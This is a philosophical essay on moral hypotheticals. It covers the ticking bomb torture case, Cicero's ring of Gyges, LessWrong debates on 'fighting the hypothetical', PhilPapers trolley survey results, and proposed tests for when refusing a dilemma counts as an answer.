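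Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. They probably aren't independent. If the police have the right person, he is more likely to know where the bomb is, which makes the combination more likely than the table suggests. Other conditions make each other less likely. A bomb that won't go off until tomorrow gives the police more time to torture the captive, but also more time to search or evacuate the city. Depending on how the conditions are related, the probability that seven conditions all hold, when each has a probability of 90 per cent, could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. To allow for this, the official should estimate each probability on the assumption that all the earlier conditions hold, and then multiply.

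Luban doesn't think the case is pure fantasy. In 1995, police in the Philippines tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker and uncovered an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven airliners and assassinate the Pope. But they tortured him for weeks, and were surprised that he survived. They had heard of possible threats to the Pope, but according to Luban they knew of no specific al-Qaeda plot. Their success can't justify the decision to torture him, because as far as they knew at the time, he could just as easily have had nothing to tell them.

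A defender can answer that even a 28 per cent chance of saving Manhattan is worth taking. That is hard to deny if only the numbers count, but Luban asks what else the same reasoning would allow. A 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand people saves ten lives on average, so may we torture nine people for it? If one of fifty captives might know where Osama bin Laden is hiding, may we torture all fifty? If a suspect won't talk, may we torture his child in front of him? Anyone who says no needs a reason other than the low chance of success, because raising the number of lives at stake can always make up for a low chance.

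McMahan thinks the captive's guilt is the main justification for torture in the ticking bomb case, and that the millions of potential victims distract us from this. He changes the case so that the captive has ordered his men to torture one innocent person at a secret location. Torturing the captive is the only way to find the victim, and it would have to be worse than what the victim will otherwise suffer. McMahan thinks it could still be permissible, because the captive is to blame for the fact that somebody must suffer. Allhoff, in *Terrorism, Ticking Time-Bombs, and Torture*, instead defends torture in exceptional cases as the lesser of two evils.

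On McMahan's view, the second condition matters more than the table suggests. If the police have the wrong man, they lack the main justification for torturing him, however many people are in danger. McMahan adds that all defensive violence involves some uncertainty, since a police officer who shoots an apparent murderer may also be mistaken. He accepts that the risk of error is generally much greater with torture, but considers this a difference of degree.

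### What Allhoff wants the case to prove

Allhoff (2005), in *A Defense of Torture*, stipulates that the police are certain of nearly everything on the list. He admits that such conditions may never occur, but doesn't think this matters, because he offers them as *sufficient* conditions for torture to be permissible. This leaves open whether torture is permissible when one of them fails. Critics who say that torture is never permissible in practice because the conditions are never met have therefore misunderstood the case, and so has anyone who thinks that meeting most of them is enough.

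He targets the belief, which he attributes to Kantians, that torture is wrong in every possible situation. He argues that if Kantianism is true, torture is impermissible even in the ticking bomb case. But it is permissible there, he says, so Kantianism is false.

The argument is valid, but an absolutist will deny that torture is permissible in the case. Allhoff says little in reply beyond calling the opposing intuition "hopelessly implausible" and suspecting people who report it of being disingenuous. Like Anscombe, who wouldn't argue with anyone who considered executing the innocent an open question, he treats his own verdict as beyond argument. That may be reasonable if nearly everyone shares the verdict, but it won't persuade the absolutists he is trying to refute.

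In a case McMahan describes, an agent of a brutal regime is torturing a captured rebel on a small island. Other rebels on the shore can't get there for an hour, but they could shoot the agent or use a device that disables a person at a distance by causing agony without injury. McMahan assumes that they may kill the agent if that is the only way to stop him. An hour of pain would stop him just as well and harm him less than death, so it seems they may inflict it instead.

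Nobody in the island case has to reveal anything, so it avoids doubts about whether a captive knows the truth or will tell it. An absolutist can still deny that the rebels are torturing the agent. Luban describes torture as a relationship in which one person sets out to terrorise another and break his spirit, and the rebels only want to stop the agent from moving. McMahan replies that the agent and the rebels both deliberately use crippling pain as a means to an end, and he finds it hard to see why an absolute prohibition would cover one and not the other. But if torture is uniquely wrong because it breaks someone's will, the island case may not undermine the ban on interrogational torture, and the argument against that ban would again depend on the ticking bomb case.

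### From the answer to a policy

The ticking bomb case probably does refute the belief that torture is always wrong in principle, at least for the many people who share Allhoff's verdict. Defenders of the case disagree about what else it shows. In the body of his 2005 article, Allhoff says that the verdict alone doesn't justify what American interrogators were doing at Guantánamo. But in the abstract, he says that his argument "paves the way" for justifying real-world torture, by eliminating Kantianism and leaving theories that are likely to allow it.

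That seems too optimistic. A utilitarian who would torture Levin's terrorist could still oppose all real torture, because of the harm to innocent suspects and torture's tendency to spread, which Luban describes. Accepting torture in the hypothetical case removes one objection to a policy of torture, but it isn't an argument for the policy. In his 2009 post, Allhoff rightly says that anyone who uses the case must explain how it bears on real decisions. They could find a real situation that meets the stipulations, or show that our verdict stays the same when we relax them.

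According to the Prindle Institute (2022), Boris Johnson, Theresa May and two other British ministers cited ticking bomb scenarios before a parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture or other cruel treatment. Stoner and Swartwood defend fanciful examples in general, but they call it a "gross abuse" of the ticking bomb case to argue that governments should have torture available because it would be right in an unrealistic story.

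So Shue and Luban have found a defect in this inference, not in the question about the bomb. The seven stipulations are consistent, and they include what a reader needs to judge whether torture is *ever* permissible. The missing institutions don't affect that judgment, but they could easily reverse a judgment about a law permitting torture. Luban is right that a legislator who thinks only about the bomb is thinking about the wrong thing. His charge of fraud is fair against someone who offers the story as an argument for such a law, but not against someone who uses it only to test an absolute principle.

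McMahan accepts that torture can be permissible but still wants the law to ban it, except where the person being tortured freely consents, as the journalist Christopher Hitchens did when he arranged to be waterboarded. Torturers have nearly always used torture wrongly, mostly against innocent people, and will seize on any legal excuse. McMahan thinks deterring them matters more than protecting the rare person who tortures for a good reason. He also thinks opponents of torture weaken their case when they insist that it could never be right, since the ticking bomb case convinces most people that it could be.

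A ban on torture would leave the police in Levin's story with a hard choice, because morality might permit or even require them to break the law. McMahan isn't sure what a court should do with an officer who tortured the terrorist and saved the city. He is inclined to refuse the officer a defence of necessity, so that other torturers can't hope for one, and to allow at most an excuse or a lighter sentence.

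## When a refusal counts as an answer

Opponents of torture sometimes reply to the ticking bomb case by saying that no such bomb has ever existed. Some ancient philosophers replied in the same way to Plato's story about a ring of invisibility, and Cicero lost patience with them. Cicero's *De Officiis* is a book about moral duty that he addressed to his son in 44 BC. (Walter Miller published the translation quoted here in 1913.)

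### Cicero and the ring of Gyges

In the story, a shepherd called Gyges climbs into a chasm opened by heavy rain and finds a bronze horse containing the body of a huge man. He takes the man's gold ring, which makes him invisible whenever he turns its bezel towards his palm. He seduces the queen, murders the king with her help and takes the throne. Cicero asks what you would do for money, power or pleasure if no god or human would ever know.

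Some philosophers, whom Cicero considers decent but "not very discerning", object that the story is fiction and the ring impossible. Cicero replies that he is asking what they would do *if* it were possible, and he compares the question to putting them on the rack. If they say they would do whatever benefited them most, they confess to being criminals at heart. If they say they would still refrain from wrongdoing, they admit that it should be avoided for its own sake.

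In Miller's text Cicero agrees that the ring is impossible, but this depends on an editor's correction. In the manuscripts he says that it *is* possible. Woolf (2013), in *Cicero and Gyges*, keeps the manuscript reading and points out that the argument is the same either way.

Just before he tells the story of the ring, Cicero says that it is wrong even to deliberate about committing an act one knows to be a crime, which is close to Anscombe's view. He evidently thinks that answering a question about the ring requires no such deliberation, and it doesn't for the wise man he describes, because that man's answer is no.

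The philosophers were probably Epicureans, since, as Woolf notes, Cicero describes Epicurus in similar terms elsewhere. Epicureans thought one good reason to be just was that wrongdoers live in fear of being found out, and the ring removes that fear. They also had a general reason to dismiss such stories because, according to Veres in *Conceivability and Expert Inference*, they discarded any proposal that someone with the relevant expertise would find implausible. An Epicurean could have answered Cicero by saying that he would have less reason to be just if he owned the ring, but that nobody owns one. Cicero would have regarded this answer as a confession.

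The impossibility of the ring is also a problem for Cicero, who thinks wrongdoing is contrary to human nature. Someone with perfect impunity might be so unlike us that we can't tell what their nature would be. The philosopher Terence Irwin defends the story by saying that we all get opportunities to do wrong with impunity. Woolf answers that we are never *certain* of impunity, and that such certainty would remove a kind of constraint on how we behave.

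Cicero gives a more ordinary case later in the same book. A man is selling a house with vermin in every bedroom and timbers so bad that it may collapse, and only he knows. Cicero says he must tell the buyer rather than keep quiet and take the full price. Because such a sale could really happen, an Epicurean who won't discuss magic rings can hardly refuse to discuss this case.

Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop of Milan, preferred to do without the ring. In his own book on duties, which appears in the Nicene and Post-Nicene Fathers' *Dogmatic Treatises, Ethical Works, and Sermons*, he promises "true examples in place of false" and begins with the biblical story of David and King Saul. Saul is hunting David with three thousand men. David creeps into the camp at night and finds Saul asleep. Killing Saul would bring David safety and a kingdom, but he takes only Saul's spear and water jug.

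If the story is true, it shows that people can resist this kind of temptation, which an invented story can't show. But it is a poor substitute for the ring, because David had a companion with him and couldn't have killed Saul unseen. He also believed that God would hold him guilty, while Cicero's question excludes detection by gods as well as men. We can't tell whether David would have spared Saul without that belief. Ambrose himself concedes that the fable makes a fair point about what an upright man would do if he could hide.

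### Accepting the stipulations

Cicero's complaint has a modern equivalent in *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* (TimS, 2012), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong that uses an example from criminal law. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside, and Charlie dies. Bob threw salt over his shoulder, sincerely believing this would protect everyone in the building. Did he kill Charlie knowingly? Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, a person knowingly causes a result only if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. Bob wasn't aware of this, so he didn't kill Charlie knowingly.

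TimS accepts the obvious objection that no jury would believe Bob, but says that how a court proves what someone was thinking is a different subject from what "knowingly" means. Somebody who keeps bringing up the jury won't learn the definition. TimS thinks people who say they would call the police in a trolley case are changing the subject in the same way.

FindLaw's *US Supreme Court Filing Guides* similarly advises lawyers to answer a Justice's hypothetical question on the facts it contains. Several lawyers have protested that the facts in their case were different, but the Justice already knew that. Justices usually ask such questions to find out what else the lawyer's proposed rule would allow.

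Scott Alexander's 2009 post *The Least Convenient Possible World* demands more of the person answering. Alexander describes asking a friend about a version of Transplant with ten patients and a traveller. The friend replied that one man's organs wouldn't be compatible with ten different people. Alexander conceded this and asked about the least convenient possible world, where everyone is compatible with everyone else, but the friend wouldn't answer.

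Alexander thinks we may reject the whole basis of an argument, or accept it and say which fact prevents it from applying. If we name a fact, we should ask ourselves what we would do if it were different, before anyone else asks us. For example, someone might say they would give most of their money to the poor if corrupt rulers didn't steal it. The obvious next step is to look for a poor country without corrupt rulers. If they buy a television instead, the rulers probably weren't their real objection.

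His readers kept proposing ways to avoid the dilemma. One suggested that the ten patients should have agreed to draw lots, with the loser's organs going to the other nine. The reply was that in the least convenient world, only the traveller has the right blood type.

A questioner can make the imagined world too inconvenient. One of TimS's readers pointed out that if "possible" is broad enough, there is a terrible world for every moral view. We could imagine a being that finds out how you make decisions and punishes you for it, whatever your method is. Since everybody would do badly in that world, it gives you no reason to change your method. A questioner should therefore make the world only as inconvenient as it has to be to remove the excuse somebody has actually given.

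*The Problem With Trolley Problems* (2010), by a LessWrong contributor called lionhearted, argues against engaging with trolley problems at all. It makes familiar objections, including that nobody is certain about outcomes and that real life always offers alternatives. Its more distinctive claim is that trolley cases teach bad habits that carry over into politics. For example, when an activist says that we must tax a rich man's yachts or let the poor starve, listeners used to two-option cases forget to ask whether there are other ways to encourage giving. lionhearted would rather discuss realistic dilemmas, such as whether a commander should leave some soldiers behind to cover a retreat, and whether to ask for volunteers or draw lots.

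lionhearted gives no evidence that the habit carries over. A critic in the comments thought the opposite more likely, because people who know trolley cases well should be quicker to notice when a politician has rigged the options. The same critic pointed out that "give me a more palatable one" is a possible reply to any list of options, which makes it useless. It works against the commander's dilemma too, since somebody can always ask whether reinforcements are coming.

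Another reader, replying to this critic, gave a better reason for caution. If you say you prefer one of two bad policies, people may report that you support it. Even if you add that you would prefer a third policy to either, a hostile listener may leave that out. TimS allows for this and endorses dodging loaded questions. A later edit to the post restates its thesis as "Notice and Justify changing the subject".

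### Declining the question and leaving the switch alone

A reader can decline to answer Switch without anyone dying, but if the passer-by in the story walks away, the trolley will kill five people. People confuse the two positions when they say "I refuse to play God, so nobody should touch the switch." They are giving a verdict about what the passer-by should do, and they have to defend it like any other. Someone who says "I'm not going to discuss this" hasn't given a verdict, even if they have good moral reasons for declining.

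Doubt also affects someone at a real switch differently from someone reading about one. One of TimS's readers imagined standing at a real switch without being sure of anything. If the five turn out to be lifelike mannequins, turning the trolley will kill someone for nothing, but if the one is a mannequin, leaving the switch alone will let five people die for nothing. So doubt by itself doesn't justify doing nothing at the switch, whereas a reader in doubt can wait until they have thought about it more.

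The 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers distinguished several kinds of non-answer. Respondents could accept both options, reject both, call the question too unclear, say there was no fact of the matter, say they were undecided, or skip the question. The survey asked what one *ought* to do in the trolley and footbridge cases, and the table gives the main results from PhilPeople's *Trolley problem* and *Footbridge*.

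| Response | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley, or push the man | 63.4% | 22.0% |
| Don't | 13.3% | 56.0% |
| The question is too unclear to answer | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| There is no fact of the matter | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| Undecided | 7.7% | 8.6% |

Unlike undecided philosophers, those who call the question unclear or say that there is no fact of the matter are giving corrective answers, because they deny an assumption behind the question. At most about 11 per cent gave corrective answers for Switch and 9 per cent for Footbridge.

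### Four tests for a refusal

Philosophers have no established standard for telling a refusal that answers a moral question from one that avoids it. The four tests below are a synthesis of the arguments on both sides, and other people might reasonably choose different ones. A legitimate refusal

1. names a presupposition of the question that fails;
2. shows that the failure affects the target belief;
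3. answers the repaired version, or says why there isn't one;
4. is one the respondent would give whichever verdict the case favoured.

Someone who says only that a case is silly hasn't given anyone a claim to check. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *hypothetical situations are not meant to exist* (2015), does better by saying that some hypotheticals are too incomplete to be worth analysing, such as asking how much energy it would take to travel back to 1983. That question presupposes a law relating energy to years travelled backwards, and nobody has supplied one. People who sense that something is wrong with a case before they can explain it can honestly say that they are suspicious and want time to think, without presenting that as an answer.

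The ring of Gyges shows why the fault also has to affect the target belief. Wilkes, who distrusted far-fetched cases generally, thought this one left out too much. Miščević (2022), in *Imagining the Ring of Gyges*, quotes her asking whether Gyges is intangible as well as invisible. If he isn't, he might bump into a policeman, and if he is, it's unclear whether he could hold a gun or a case full of banknotes. Cora Diamond's *What if x isn't the number of sheep?* (2002) defends the story. According to the reply to Wilkes that Miščević reports, Glaucon, the character who tells the story in Plato, only needs us to imagine that there is no risk of discovery. He doesn't have to describe the laws of nature in a world with such rings.

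Diamond seems to be right. Glaucon wants to show that people are just only because they fear the consequences of being unjust, and whether Gyges can walk through walls has no bearing on that. But it does matter whether other people would know about the ring, which Wilkes also asks. If they did, they might blame Gyges for every unsolved crime, and he would still have something to fear. Cicero had already ruled this out by stipulating that nobody would even suspect.

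A story told by one of Alexander's readers illustrates the case for answering a repaired version of a faulty dilemma. The instructor in a number theory class handed out theorems without saying which were true. Students had to prove the true ones, disprove the false ones, and find the most general true theorem that resembled each false one. Someone who finds a fault in a moral case can similarly answer the nearest sound version, from which the author can often still learn what they presumably wanted to know. Yudkowsky does this in his two-part answer when he says what would be right for a being that really could know the facts.

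Sometimes a dilemma has no single answer, and nothing in it needs repair. If a trolley driver has one man on each track, we could say which one he ought to kill only by adding a difference between the men, and that would change the question.

Most faulty cases can be repaired in a sentence, so it is fair to expect respondents to make the repair themselves, though critics might say that this is the author's job. If a respondent won't accept any repair, we may doubt that the fault was ever the reason for refusing.

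The fourth test is whether the respondent is consistent. A prosecutor who calls Bob's salt too absurd to discuss, but happily discusses an equally absurd story that would convict him, isn't really objecting to absurdity. Her objection could still be correct, because a biased person can notice a genuine fault, so failing this test doesn't prove that the question was sound. But it does suggest that repairing the question won't change her mind.

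It is hard to know how you would have reacted to a different case, but you can check how you have reacted to similar ones. In the PhilPapers survey, about as many philosophers rejected the question about Footbridge as the one about Switch, although most favoured acting in Switch and not in Footbridge. This is weak evidence that they weren't rejecting the questions just to avoid an unwelcome verdict. The percentages don't show whether the same people rejected both.

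The Epicureans were fairly consistent if they dismissed every implausible story, as Veres describes. But if Cicero reports them fairly, they only repeated that the ring was impossible. They didn't explain why this mattered to a question about their motives, or say what they would do if they were merely very unlikely to be caught.

### Switch and Footbridge

"I would call the police" isn't a legitimate refusal of Switch, because it adds an option that Thomson excluded and doesn't deny anything the case presupposes. A better objection is that popular versions don't explain how the six people came to be on the tracks. The omission matters on Foot's moderate view that the duty not to injure is *generally* stricter than the duty to help, but not on the view that killing one is *always* worse than letting five die.

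A respondent discussing Foot's belief can therefore reject the popular version of Switch, and add that the passer-by may turn the trolley if all six people are workmen who had the same warnings and pay. To be consistent, the respondent would also have to mention the missing fact when the usual verdict suits them.

The PhilPapers wording also allows a philosopher who thinks both acts are permissible to deny that either is what you *ought* to do. This matters if the case is meant to test whether we have a duty to save the greater number. The repaired question is "May you turn it?", and she answers yes. She passes all four tests if she is right that both acts are permissible and would say the same when most people thought turning was forbidden.

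The usual complaint about Footbridge is that a man's body couldn't stop a trolley. This fails the first test because the collision is only improbable, and the second because a brake pedal could stop the trolley instead. People who accept the pedal and still say that you may not push the man have answered the question. In Loop, too, a man's body has to stop a trolley, so anyone who complains about the physics of Footbridge but lets the passer-by turn the trolley in Loop is probably objecting to the push.

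Other people say they would ask the large man to jump. Unless the dilemma's author has ruled this out, they have found a gap that matters, because letting a volunteer die is very different from killing someone who wants to live. (One of lionhearted's readers wondered whether it would be right even to ask, since a good man might feel he had to say yes.) The author can easily close the gap by adding that you ask the man and he refuses, with the trolley still coming.

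### A doctor or a homeless man

Suppose a driverless car with failed brakes is about to hit either a doctor or a homeless man, and somebody asks which of them it should kill. The description gives only their social status. A respondent can reply that status is no reason to kill anyone, which rejects the question's assumption that the description makes one of them the right person to kill. This reply directly addresses the belief at issue, that the lives of high-status people deserve more protection.

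The question can be repaired by asking what rule the car should follow when nothing relevant distinguishes two people. The respondent can answer with one of the impartial rules that Paulo and colleagues tested, but still has to face the fact that somebody will die.

The refusal depends on a moral claim that someone could dispute, perhaps by arguing that the car should spare the doctor because she saves lives. The reason to spare her would then be her patients, and we could test this by asking whether the car should still spare her if she had retired.

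Miščević imagines a reader of the Switch case who wonders whether to treat small children, very talented artists or friends differently, and who concludes that every life has the same value. Anyone who gives this reason has to apply it to people they admire. A respondent who won't rank a doctor above a homeless man, but quickly saves a nurse instead of a banker, objects only to that particular ranking, not to ranking people by status. Someone can consistently ignore status and still save a child before a pensioner, as long as they can explain why the years a person has left should count.

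### When the facts change after each reply

One of lionhearted's readers, AlanCrowe, thinks many trolley discussions are a social game that the person answering can't win. If you won't push the large man, the questioner says you have murdered five people, and if you do, that you were arrogant to be so sure it would work.

The questioner assumes in the first accusation that the push is certain to succeed, and in the second that it may fail. The question needs one fixed set of facts, which the questioner hasn't supplied. This is a problem whichever belief the question is meant to test, because a verdict can't count for or against a belief until we know which facts the verdict is about. The respondent can repair the question by giving one verdict for a push that is sure to work and another for a push that may fail. Because the questioner condemns both answers, the respondent can also easily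 object to the question without favouring either.

A questioner can change the facts of a dilemma without tricking the respondent. Thomson did this constantly, and Alexander did it when his friend brought up compatibility. Thomson let her readers' verdict on the earlier case stand and then asked about a new one, while Alexander changed only the fact that his friend had used as an excuse. In AlanCrowe's game, however, the questioner takes the respondent's answer to one story and judges it as an answer to another. A respondent who suspects this can ask the questioner to settle the facts first.

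People also suspect a trap when nobody has set one. One of TimS's readers used to be infuriated by students who fought hypotheticals. The reader now tells such people that they evidently don't trust the motives behind the question, that this is fair, and that the subject can wait until they do. When another reader asked how well this works, the first answered "Poorly," but said it worked better than anything else they had tried.
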